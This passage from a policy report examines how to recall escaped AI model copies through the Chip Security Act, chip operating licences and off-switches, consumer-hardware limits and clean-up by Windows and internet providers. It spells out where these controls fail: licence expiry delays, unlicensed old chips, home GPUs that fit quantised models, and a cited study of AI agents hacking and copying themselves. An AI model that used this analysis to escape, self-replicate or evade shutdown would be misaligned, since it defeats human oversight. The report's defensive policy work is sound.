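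Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered much more choice. An exporter could satisfy it through periodic inspections of the site where the chips were supposed to be, periodic certification by a company headquartered in the United States that it still controlled them, timed replies to a landmark server, or other methods approved by the Commerce Department. A House committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. Infobae's description from November, which lists inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, matches the draft. On that reading, the act requires companies to verify where their chips are but does not require them to fit a tracker.

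The choice of method makes a large difference for a recall, because a signed reply can show in a fraction of a second whether the chips are still there, while a count every January can't show whether they are still there in June. Companies might choose signed replies even without recalls in mind, since Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that they were the cheapest option.

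The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected to the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly comply, though they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The tool Nvidia now requires some customers to use makes it hard to argue that the requirements are unworkable, at least for recent chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate concern, that attackers could exploit the added features. Any new software in a data centre carries that risk, but it is smaller for a chip that only signs a reply than for one that also accepts commands from outside.

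The act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets US defence policy each year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act, and that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, would work to keep it in the final bill. The act was still pending when Huang testified on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which favours such laws, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

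If the act passes, it will cover only some of the hardware that an escaped copy could use. The original text applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so an American data centre would not have to verify the location of the chips it keeps. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a summary by supporters, adds that companies would have to report credible information about diverted chips and that the Commerce Department could enforce the security requirements. Those reports might lead investigators to an unregistered cluster. However, Infobae notes that the act would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose that in 2027, in a bill that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online.

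## Operating licences and off-switches built into AI chips

A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but the chip keeps running. An operating licence could stop the chip, because the licence expires and its issuer can refuse to renew it.

Two American research organisations published designs of this kind in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND wrote the other, and called their mechanism "offline licensing" because a chip can check a licence without an internet connection. Both teams were thinking mainly of export controls and smuggled chips. An escaped copy is a different problem because it may be running on chips that their owner bought legally.

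### How a chip checks its licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that a chipmaker could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a number for the licence itself, and the amount of work the chip may do. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the firmware contains the matching public key for checking the signature.

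The check then works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the chipmaker signed its firmware and that the version is not too old. Without this step, an owner could load firmware that has no licence check.
2. It looks for a stored licence that carries its own identity number, a valid signature, a sensible allowance, and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
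4. The meter falls as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing.

To get a licence, the owner collects the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the regulator. The owner can do this by email, so the data centre itself doesn't need an internet connection. The regulator decides whether to grant the licence and signs it, and the chipmaker's servers can distribute the signed licences. Petrie would not leave the decision to the chipmaker, which has its own reasons not to refuse customers.

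Each licence in this design allows a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The example licence permits 10¹⁵, enough for six to eight days of continuous running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for these chips. Every AI chip can count cycles, whereas a licence that expires on a calendar date needs a clock the owner cannot change.

The drawback is that unused licences never expire, so an owner with several in reserve could keep a chip running after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator ask for signed proof that the chip has used up its old licences before sending new ones. An expiry date on each licence would also solve the problem, if the chip had a trustworthy clock.

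A chip's owner controls the cables and can block a direct "off" command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. Blocking messages doesn't help the owner avoid this kind of shutdown, because a chip that receives nothing eventually stops when its licence expires.

### From refusal to shutdown

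Suppose a licence lasts 30 days, the owner renews it only when it runs out, and the authority decides at a random moment to stop the chip. The licence is equally likely to have any time from 0 to 30 days left, so the chip runs for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. If many chips have evenly spread renewal dates, a third stop within 10 days of the decision and the last ones stop after 30.

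An escaped copy could do a lot in that time. If each copy started 0.3 new ones a week, as in the earlier example, 100 copies would become about 308 in 30 days if nothing else stopped them. The person or agent running a copy can also see when the licence will expire, and so has time to move.

Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, after 12 hours on average for a one-day licence, but they also make honest owners depend more on the licensing service. If that service failed for three days, every chip on a one-day licence would stop, as would about a tenth of those on 30-day licences. Licences of at least several days would leave time to restore communication, if necessary by satellite or by carrying licence files to the data centre on a storage device.

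An authority could use long licences in normal times and shorter ones when it expects trouble. This would help only if it had some warning, because licences already issued would remain valid until they expire. If the authority switched from 30-day to one-day licences on the first of the month, some chips would still have valid 30-day licences until the end of the month.

The firmware version is also limited by the number of spare fuses on the chip. It would burn these tiny fuses to record used licences in a way the owner cannot undo, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and used one per licence, it could take a new licence only every 18 days over a five-year working life. Petrie also suggests avoiding the shortage by having the chip generate a random number and the regulator sign a licence for that number alone, so that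 the chip needs no permanent record.

### Where the designs put the check

The CNAS design places a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module blocks the chip unless the chip's firmware, software and licence are all current, which also forces owners to install security fixes. Much of the technology is already in use. iPhones rely on similar hardware to keep out unauthorised apps, and many online games use it against cheating. But CNAS acknowledges that these commercial versions don't usually have to withstand a well-funded owner who can open the case.

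CNAS proposes working in stages. Exported chips would first get licences through a firmware update, at least in places where smuggling is likely. Tamper-evident chips, which show permanent traces if someone interferes with them, would follow, and then tamper-proof ones. Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody looks for it, so the scheme also needs inspections and a register of who owns which chips.

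The RAND study paired offline licensing with a mechanism called the "fixed set", which limits a chip's fast connections to a particular group of other chips. This would make it hard to combine thousands of smuggled chips into a training cluster, but it would not affect an escaped copy that fits on one server. For the licence, Kulp and colleagues suggested comparing readings from several meters, so that tampering with one would show. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing both mechanisms now, without waiting for more ambitious designs.

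Petrie's firmware version would be the fastest to introduce. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, and he concluded from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already had the main security features required. He also expected it to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it does not have to detect what the chip is computing. However, only Nvidia can sign new firmware for its chips, so the plan depends on its cooperation.

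*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) later proposed moving the check into the chip's own circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would sit among the computing circuits. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as sending data left or right, and performs it only while it has an allowance. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. To get more, the block sends the authority a fresh random number to sign.

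An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, whereas someone attacking a computer usually needs to succeed only once. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million of the 80 billion on an H100, or 0.5%. The blocks hold no secret that someone could extract, since checking a signature takes only the public key. Owners also cannot collect licences for random numbers that the chip has yet to generate, although the authority would still have to refuse requests that came suspiciously early.

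The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. It seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that can see all the data going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the chip's secret keys and can also destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce a licence or many other rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that bypassing the check leave the chip permanently unusable, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware.

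FlexHEG's designers mainly had treaties in mind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies it to agreements between countries that do not trust each other. In one version, every chip would have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working. If updates were withheld to shut the chips down, they would take 45 days on average to stop.

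| Design | What it enforces | Where | Hardening needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | Current firmware, software and licence | Security module on each data-centre chip | Tamper evidence, then tamper-proofing | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading chipmakers |
| RAND, 2024 | A usage allowance; a fixed group of connected chips | On the chip | Several meters that check one another | Proposal; the firmware licence develops it further |
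| Firmware licence, 2024 | An allowance of clock cycles | Firmware of new and existing chips | Signed firmware, a bar on old versions, memory the owner cannot rewrite | About a year, with the chipmaker's help |
| Embedded off-switch, 2025 | An allowance of operations | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Audits of the design and of finished chips; several kinds of cryptography | Years, because it needs a new generation of chips |
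| FlexHEG, 2025 | Licences and other rules | Second processor in a sealed enclosure | An enclosure that can resist a state | Years for the full version; simpler ones sooner |

FlexHEG's enclosure may be the hardest part to build. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found only four devices on sale with the top rating in the US standard for tamper resistance. These protect small processors that handle cryptographic keys. An AI accelerator gives off far more heat, and its enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker access to the chip.

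Several of these designs also aim for a kind of security that suits controlling training better than stopping an escaped copy. The firmware licence relies on physical attacks being hard to repeat on thousands of chips, and the embedded off-switch is meant to protect groups of more than 10,000. An escaped copy may need only eight chips, and unlocking a single server might be expensive but feasible even if unlocking a whole training cluster is not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes periodic authorisation for chips, predicts that such features would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but does not claim they would be perfectly secure.

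### A licence stops a chip, not an AI

An ordinary operating licence does not depend on which model the chip is running. To stop an escaped copy, the authority therefore has to know which chips the copy is using or stop every chip it might be using.

Investigators hardly need a licence system if they know which chips the escaped copy is running on and the cloud provider is willing to help. The provider can isolate the machine in minutes, long before a licence runs out. Licences are more useful when investigators have identified the chips but the owner ignores their requests, or when someone has stolen the chips.

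Often they will know less than that. They may have traced a copy to a provider with 10,000 accelerators without knowing which customer is running it. Refusing to renew any of the provider's licences would stop 9,992 other chips along with the eight running the copy. Refusing licences worldwide would shut down AI services, including any that defenders were using to search for the copy. Once the authority started issuing licences again, anyone who still had the weights could reload them.

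A more selective approach would be to renew a licence only after auditors have seen proof of how the owner is using the chips, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. During a recall, each customer of the suspect provider might have to send a signed report of the software on its machines. Honest customers would then get their chips back first, and investigators could concentrate on the rest. This would be slow and unpleasant, and the reports would have to cover the model weights, which they normally leave out.

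Licences could also apply to particular models. Petrie mentions a future version of the embedded off-switch that would permit only specific weights or approved tasks. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar scheme for FlexHEG, in which authorities would sign popular models as safe and most chips that serve customers could run those models without a licence. The chips' owners would need a licence only for other work.

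Restricting chips to a list of approved models would come closest to stopping an AI system itself. A stolen proprietary model would not be on the list, so it would not start on a restricted chip, whoever owned the chip. But an escaped copy of an approved open-weight model would start normally. Signing a model as safe is also risky if nobody can withdraw the approval later, because the model's dangers may emerge only after its release.

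### How quickly licensed chips would spread

Suppose every new chip has the licence check from a certain date, nobody retires an old chip, and the total computing power of all installed chips grows *g*-fold a year. If the total is 1 at the start, it is *g*ⁿ after *n* years. The old chips still account for 1 of that, so the share of computing power with the licence check is:

1 − 1/*g*ⁿ

Petrie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months, or about 2.3-fold growth a year. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend can continue past 2030, when it would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production, so the table also shows a slower rate.

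| Years after the first licensed chips | Share if growth is 2.3-fold a year | Share if growth is 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 33% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% |
| 3 | 92% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 87% |

These percentages are shares of computing power. The share of chips would be lower, because new chips are faster than old ones. If a million old chips remained, they would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. With H100s, each server would have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a fairly large model. Some old chips would break or be scrapped, and the formula doesn't account for this, but anyone attempting a recall could not count on it.

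Old chips matter less for training. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add built-in FlexHEG hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then stay useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if chipmakers began in January 2027, the older chips would stop being useful for this purpose between late 2030 and late 2034. But a chip that is too slow to compete in training can still run a finished model, so escaped copies could keep using old hardware well after that.

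If computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, waiting two years before the first licensed chip goes on sale leaves 5.3 times as much unlicensed computing power as there is today. Waiting four years leaves about 28 times as much.

A firmware update is the only listed option that would turn existing chips into licensed ones. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it where they legally can. Elsewhere, owners might have to install it to keep their warranty or to remain eligible for future purchases. Large cloud companies would probably comply because they want to keep buying chips, but someone with a few second-hand servers and no warranty would have little reason to.

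### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025, after its denial to the Chinese regulator, Nvidia published a general statement against such features, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* attributes the statement to David Reber, the company's chief security officer.

Reber was also answering American politicians and commentators who wanted a way to disable chips remotely. He called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. His precedent was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way to read what users encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users did not trust it.

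Supporters of licences reply that nothing about the scheme is secret. The chip's owner knows about the licence and requests each renewal, and nobody needs to connect to the chip from outside. CNAS argues that governing chips requires neither hidden monitoring nor insecure back doors. The Clipper comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a key for signing licences cannot decrypt anyone's data.

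This answers the charge of secrecy but not the parking-brake objection, because a company that buys a licensed chip still depends on somebody else's permission to use it, however openly the seller says so. Reber accepts optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia has since made its own monitoring software compulsory for some overseas customers, which weakens the distinction between optional and compulsory software, although the software is for tracking chips, not turning them off.

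### A single target for attackers

Reber's strongest point is that the design has a single point of failure. Putting 10,000 security blocks on a chip makes it hard to unlock but doesn't prevent someone from wrongly locking it, because all the blocks need licences from the same authority.

A thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and the off-switch would stop working. An attacker who instead destroyed every copy of the key would eventually shut down every chip that depended on it, and an enemy state might find that attack more attractive.

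Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several countries and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use them. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would affect only some of them. These precautions are sensible, and similar ones already protect other valuable keys. But a chip that needs no licence cannot fail in this way, so a hospital that runs AI software on its own accelerators would be taking on a new risk, however small, to guard against an emergency that may never happen.

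### Abuse by governments and distrust among buyers

A government that controlled chip licences could use them against a company it disliked, or against another country. The disputed US order against Anthropic in June 2026 affected only two models. In a similar dispute, a government could use chip licences to cut off all of a company's computing power.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control over chips could lead to serious abuse. Their main safeguard is to share the power among several governments, and its effect depends on how many signatures a licence needs. Suppose five governments can sign licences. If one signature is enough, a chip stops only when all five refuse to sign. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chip, including a hostile one. If three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to stop it. Any rule that protects owners from a single hostile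 government also makes an emergency shutdown harder to organise.

Another safeguard is baseline rules that would guarantee some computing even to owners without a licence. For example, a chip might always be allowed to work in a small cluster with limited connections to the outside. Petrie and colleagues reason that people with bad intentions can get that much computing power elsewhere. This makes sense for a treaty on training, but an escaped copy could run on an eight-chip server, which is also a small cluster. For a recall, the guarantee would have to be limited to approved models.

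In an article reproduced by CNAS (2024), Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, compares chip controls to the seismometers that detect secret nuclear tests. The comparison fits a chip that only proves what it has been doing, but not an operating licence, which needs stronger safeguards because it can switch the chip off.

Buyers may respond by choosing chips without licences. Chinese officials were suspicious even of chips that Nvidia said had no off-switch. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's regulator demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20. An openly announced American licence would give China another reason to buy from its own manufacturers, and an escaped copy could run on those chips without a licence.

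CNAS replies that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only they would have to agree. CNAS also proposes rewarding chipmakers that cooperate. A later CNAS publication (2024) recommends that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that have them. A Chinese company might accept a licensed chip if it could not buy an equally good one elsewhere, but this incentive weakens as Chinese chips improve.

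FlexHEG's designers would publish the whole design so that any country could examine it. Buyers would still need to know that the factory had built the chips to that design. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ways of checking this, found none sufficient alone and recommended combining several. Petrie and colleagues propose taking some finished chips apart and comparing them with the published design. That comparison could work between governments but is beyond most companies.

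### Foster's planned licence bill

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence check before advanced chips go online. The idea is older than the current debate over the Chip Security Act. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a US lawmaker's 2025 proposal to combine location checks with restrictions on starting up a chip.

Much will depend on how often a chip has to check its licence. If it checks only at startup, a thief could not use a stolen chip without a licence. But a data-centre server may run for months between restarts, and an AI copy already on it would keep running. Only a licence that also expires while the chip is running would help against such a copy.

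Foster will also have to decide which chips to include. A bill limited to exports would be easier to pass, since it would build on existing controls and affect fewer American companies. But it would leave out chips in American data centres, where an escaped copy could rent a server as easily as anywhere else. If the bill included those chips, US companies would need their government's permission to keep using their own computers, and Nvidia would probably find many allies in opposing that.

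## Copies running on consumer hardware

No cloud provider controls a home computer, and its owner can run it without anyone's permission. Whether an escaped copy can run on one depends mostly on the model's size.

### Which models fit on a home machine

The memory a model needs follows from its number of weights, also called parameters, and the number of bits that store each one:

weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 = bytes

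Developers often publish models at 16 bits per weight. Anyone who has the files can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, a step called quantisation, which shrinks the model and usually makes it slightly less accurate. At 4 bits:

27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 gigabytes

1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 gigabytes

At 16 bits, the smaller model takes up 54 gigabytes of memory, more than any gaming card has. Quantisation shrinks it enough to run on a good gaming PC instead of a data-centre chip. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, often several gigabytes on a long task.

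Memory also limits speed, because the chip has to read the model's weights once to produce each fragment of text (about three quarters of an English word). Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, reads 1,792 gigabytes a second. With a 13.5-gigabyte model, it can therefore produce at most about 133 fragments a second, and actual speeds are lower.

| Machine | Memory | Memory speed | Largest model at 4 bits, with no working memory | Top speed with 27 billion weights |
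|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5070) | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 24 billion weights | Does not fit |
| Cheaper card with more memory (Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti) | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | 32 billion | 33 fragments a second |
| Top gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 64 billion | 133 |
| Small AI workstation (Nvidia DGX Spark) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 256 billion | 20 |
| Unified-memory desktop (Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra) | Up to 512 GB | 819 GB/s | About 1 trillion | 61 |

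In a unified-memory machine, such as the DGX Spark, the main processor and the graphics processor share one large pool of memory. These machines hold much larger models than a gaming card does, but they read them from memory more slowly. Twenty fragments a second is faster than most people read, but an agent may write 50,000 fragments of reasoning and commands during one job. That would take about 42 minutes at that speed and a little over 6 minutes at the RTX 5090's.

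Many large models partly avoid this limit because they use only some of their weights for each fragment. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion for each fragment. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 117.5 gigabytes, which just fits in a DGX Spark's memory, and the machine reads only 11 gigabytes per fragment. This limits the speed to about 25 fragments a second, slightly more than for the 27-billion-weight model.

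A trillion-weight model would almost fill the largest Mac Studio, and the biggest open-weight models are already larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits per weight, it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which would take three of those desktops linked together. A few enthusiasts own such a set-up, but a copy looking for a new host would rarely find one.

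### How far home machines lag behind

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

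Epoch AI's newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, including those too large to run on a home computer. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months. Epoch AI (2026) put the average at four months for the period since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for a copy that spreads by breaking into computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind in this area.

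The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months would become nearly eight. But a model that is half a year behind can still do a lot of damage. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

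These lags affect a recall differently depending on whether the concern is one particular model or a level of ability. An escaped model's files don't shrink. If a trillion-weight model escaped in 2027, its copies would still need about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits in 2030, and they would reach more homes only as home machines gained memory. Home machines are gaining memory, but the growth is hard to measure. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) reports that 6.8% of surveyed gaming PCs had a 16-gigabyte card in August 2025. By November 2026 the figure was 17%.

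Home machines can run models of a given ability much sooner because developers keep fitting the same skills into smaller models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) attributes this to quantisation, better use of tools, and techniques that let a model spend more computing on each answer. Tunguz claims that the size needed to match GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, fell 450-fold in 23 months, and that an equivalent now runs on a phone. There is little doubt that the required size is falling, but the 450-fold figure rests on one short programming test and a guess at GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published.

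A model as capable as Claude Mythos, which Jeff Watkins thought too demanding to replicate in practice, might soon need less hardware. If Epoch's estimate for gaming cards still held, a model with similar benchmark scores would run on one by about April 2027, a year after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It could take longer, because open-weight models seem to have fallen further behind since Epoch made that estimate. The original Mythos weights would still need a data centre, but an escape of the smaller model would be much harder to reverse than an escape of Mythos.

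### Which measures reach a home computer

Cloud takedowns don't work on a home computer because there is no account to suspend and no provider to isolate the machine. The police can seize it with a warrant, but they need an address first. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point pointed out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI already runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and said "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

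Identity checks don't apply to consumer hardware either, since shops sell graphics cards to anyone and owners resell them privately. The checks could still stop a copy on a home computer from renting more computing power, which would help keep it small.

Nvidia's attestation and location tools are for data-centre chips, and so are the main licence designs. US export rules have restricted sales of the fastest gaming cards to China since October 2023, but they don't add an off-switch to the cards. So of the four measures, only identity checks affect a copy running at home, and only indirectly.

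Most chip proposals were designed for larger systems, so they leave out gaming cards. *Small models, big threats* notes that US officials justified chip controls partly by the risk of "inference at scale", and that the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Recent gaming cards also lack the fast direct links that join thousands of chips into a training cluster, so exempting them does little to weaken controls on secret training.

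There are also practical reasons for an exemption. Without one, millions of people would need licences to play games. Owners also have the cards at home and can examine them for as long as they like, so any protection would have to survive without locked cages or inspectors. An exemption therefore seems sensible even for someone who worries about escaped copies, at least until someone designs a protection that could work under those conditions.

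### How many home machines are capable enough

Nobody publishes a count of gaming cards by memory size, but it can be roughly estimated from the monthly survey of users' computers by Valve, which runs the game shop Steam. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), reports that 17.07% of the surveyed PCs had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory in November and 2.32% had 24. A quantised model with 27 billion weights would fit on nearly all of these PCs, which together make up about 19% of those surveyed.

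Valve last gave a figure of 132 million monthly users for 2021. For a higher estimate, Jon Peddie Research's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) forecasts about 3 billion graphics processors in use by 2029, with separate graphics cards or chips in about a quarter of PCs:

Low: 132 million × 19% ≈ 25 million

High: 3 billion × 25% × 19% ≈ 140 million

The high figure is probably much too high, because it assumes that every PC with a separate graphics chip is as well equipped as a Steam user's and relies on a forecast for 2029. The low figure leaves out people who don't use Steam.

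The survey is also unreliable. The 16-gigabyte share fell by 9.28 percentage points in November, and people do not replace that many cards in a month. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* reports that Valve had been recording the memory of some cards incorrectly. In July, TechRadar put the share with at least 16 gigabytes at 36%, which would raise the low estimate to 48 million. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of tens of millions.

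The RTX 5090, on which Epoch based its estimate, is much rarer. The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) gives its share as 0.41%, or roughly half a million to three million cards by the same method. A PC without a suitable card can instead keep the weights in its ordinary memory. About 37% of the surveyed PCs had 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for the same 27-billion-weight model. A typical recent PC reads this memory at around 90 gigabytes a second, so the 50,000-fragment job would take a little over two hours.

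Home computers give small models an almost unlimited supply of suitable hardware, but a copy would still have to get onto those machines. *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, in The Decoder, reports that Palisade's public simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but the simulator assumed an unlimited supply of targets as easy to break into as those in Palisade's experiment. The researchers call this an upper limit, partly because they had told the agents which machines to attack. Most home routers also block incoming connections that nobody inside the house has requested.

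### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia tried limiting the use of gaming cards in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many that gamers could not find any. Mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, meant repeating a calculation called hashing as fast as possible, and gaming cards were good at it. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia announced that the software driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and halve its speed. Miners could buy a separate line of processors instead.

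Nvidia did not limit crypto mining on cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. It was confident that its limit on the RTX 3060 would hold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reports that Nvidia told a sceptical journalist the limit did not depend on the driver alone, because the driver, the chip and its firmware checked one another.

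The mining limit first failed within a month of the launch, when Nvidia itself released a developer driver that contained internal code for removing it, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver restored the limit, but Nvidia could not take back the copies of the first driver that people had already downloaded. In May 2021, Nvidia put a revised limit on newly made cards of several other models.

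By August, mining software had recovered about 70% of full speed. Early in 2022, hackers stole about a terabyte of Nvidia's data and threatened to publish driver and firmware code and a way around the limit. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software restored full speed on most of the limited cards. An independent test confirmed this, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. TechPowerUp also reported that, slightly later, NiceHash recovered 90% of full speed on two models with a newer version of the limit.

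The limit had lasted a little over fourteen months. By then it hardly mattered commercially, because card prices had been falling since at least January, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use software to limit what home cards can do. Once one team had worked out how to bypass the mining limit, every owner could download the workaround. A recall would need a limit to hold on nearly all cards for as long as the weights survived, but the mining limit held fully for only a few months. It also didn't cover older cards, which would be the main problem for an AI limit introduced today.

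The episode is weaker evidence about a feature designed into the chip from the start. Nvidia's limit had to detect one calculation among everything a gaming card does, whereas an operating licence only requires counting how much work the chip has done. Nvidia also introduced the limit partway through a product generation, to make the cards less attractive to miners, and it had already sold each card by the time someone unlocked it. A chipmaker that planned for determined attackers would probably do better. But buyers could still take the chip apart at home, and designs such as the embedded off-switch are not presented as protecting a single chip from such an owner.

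### Cleaning up through Windows and internet providers

Operating system makers are one of two kinds of company that can already reach home computers in large numbers. Windows ran on 93.57% of the PCs in Valve's November survey, and Microsoft regularly sends Windows machines updates that find and remove malicious software. If Microsoft had the fingerprint of a stolen weight file, it could look for that file in the same way.

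This would work best on computers whose owners don't know they are hosting a copy. As in a cloud takedown, fingerprints miss altered files, including quantised ones, and can't distinguish an escaped copy of an open-weight model from one the owner downloaded. In those cases, Microsoft would have to look for traces of the break-in or for the copy's harness.

Owners are also more likely to notice an AI copy than ordinary malware. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, so a day of constant work could use 13.8 kilowatt-hours, more than some households use for everything else. The fans would be loud and games would stutter. An owner who asked a repair shop about these problems might lead investigators to an unknown copy.

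Internet providers know which customer was using a network address at a given time. If a hospital reports an attack from that address, the provider can warn the customer, restrict the connection until someone has cleaned the computer, or cut it off. Slow uploads give the provider time to act. At 20 megabits a second, a common upload speed for a home connection, sending a 13.5-gigabyte model takes an hour and a half, while a 500-gigabyte model takes more than two days. A provider that acts within a day could therefore stop a large model from copying itself to another machine, but probably not a small one. Without a complaint, the provider has little evidence to act on, because a copy that runs on a home computer sends only text and commands over the network.

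Clean-up may have only a modest effect, since national clean-up centres made no visible difference to the Conficker botnet. But even partial clean-up would reduce the number of machines attacking others, and it could start immediately because the companies and update systems already exist.

None of this helps much when the owner wants to keep the copy. The owner controls the computer's security software and can keep the computer offline. If the model was stolen, the police may be able to get a warrant and seize the computer. But possessing an open-weight model is usually legal, so the police might have no grounds for a search until they could connect the copy to a crime.

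## Copies running in data centres that do not cooperate

A data centre can run far larger models than a home computer, and some operators would leave an escaped copy running even if its developer asked them to stop it. An operator may be hiding smuggled chips, be outside the reach of American law, make its money by ignoring complaints, or want to keep the copy for its own use. A measure that works against one of these operators can be useless against another.

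| Facility | What fails | What still works |
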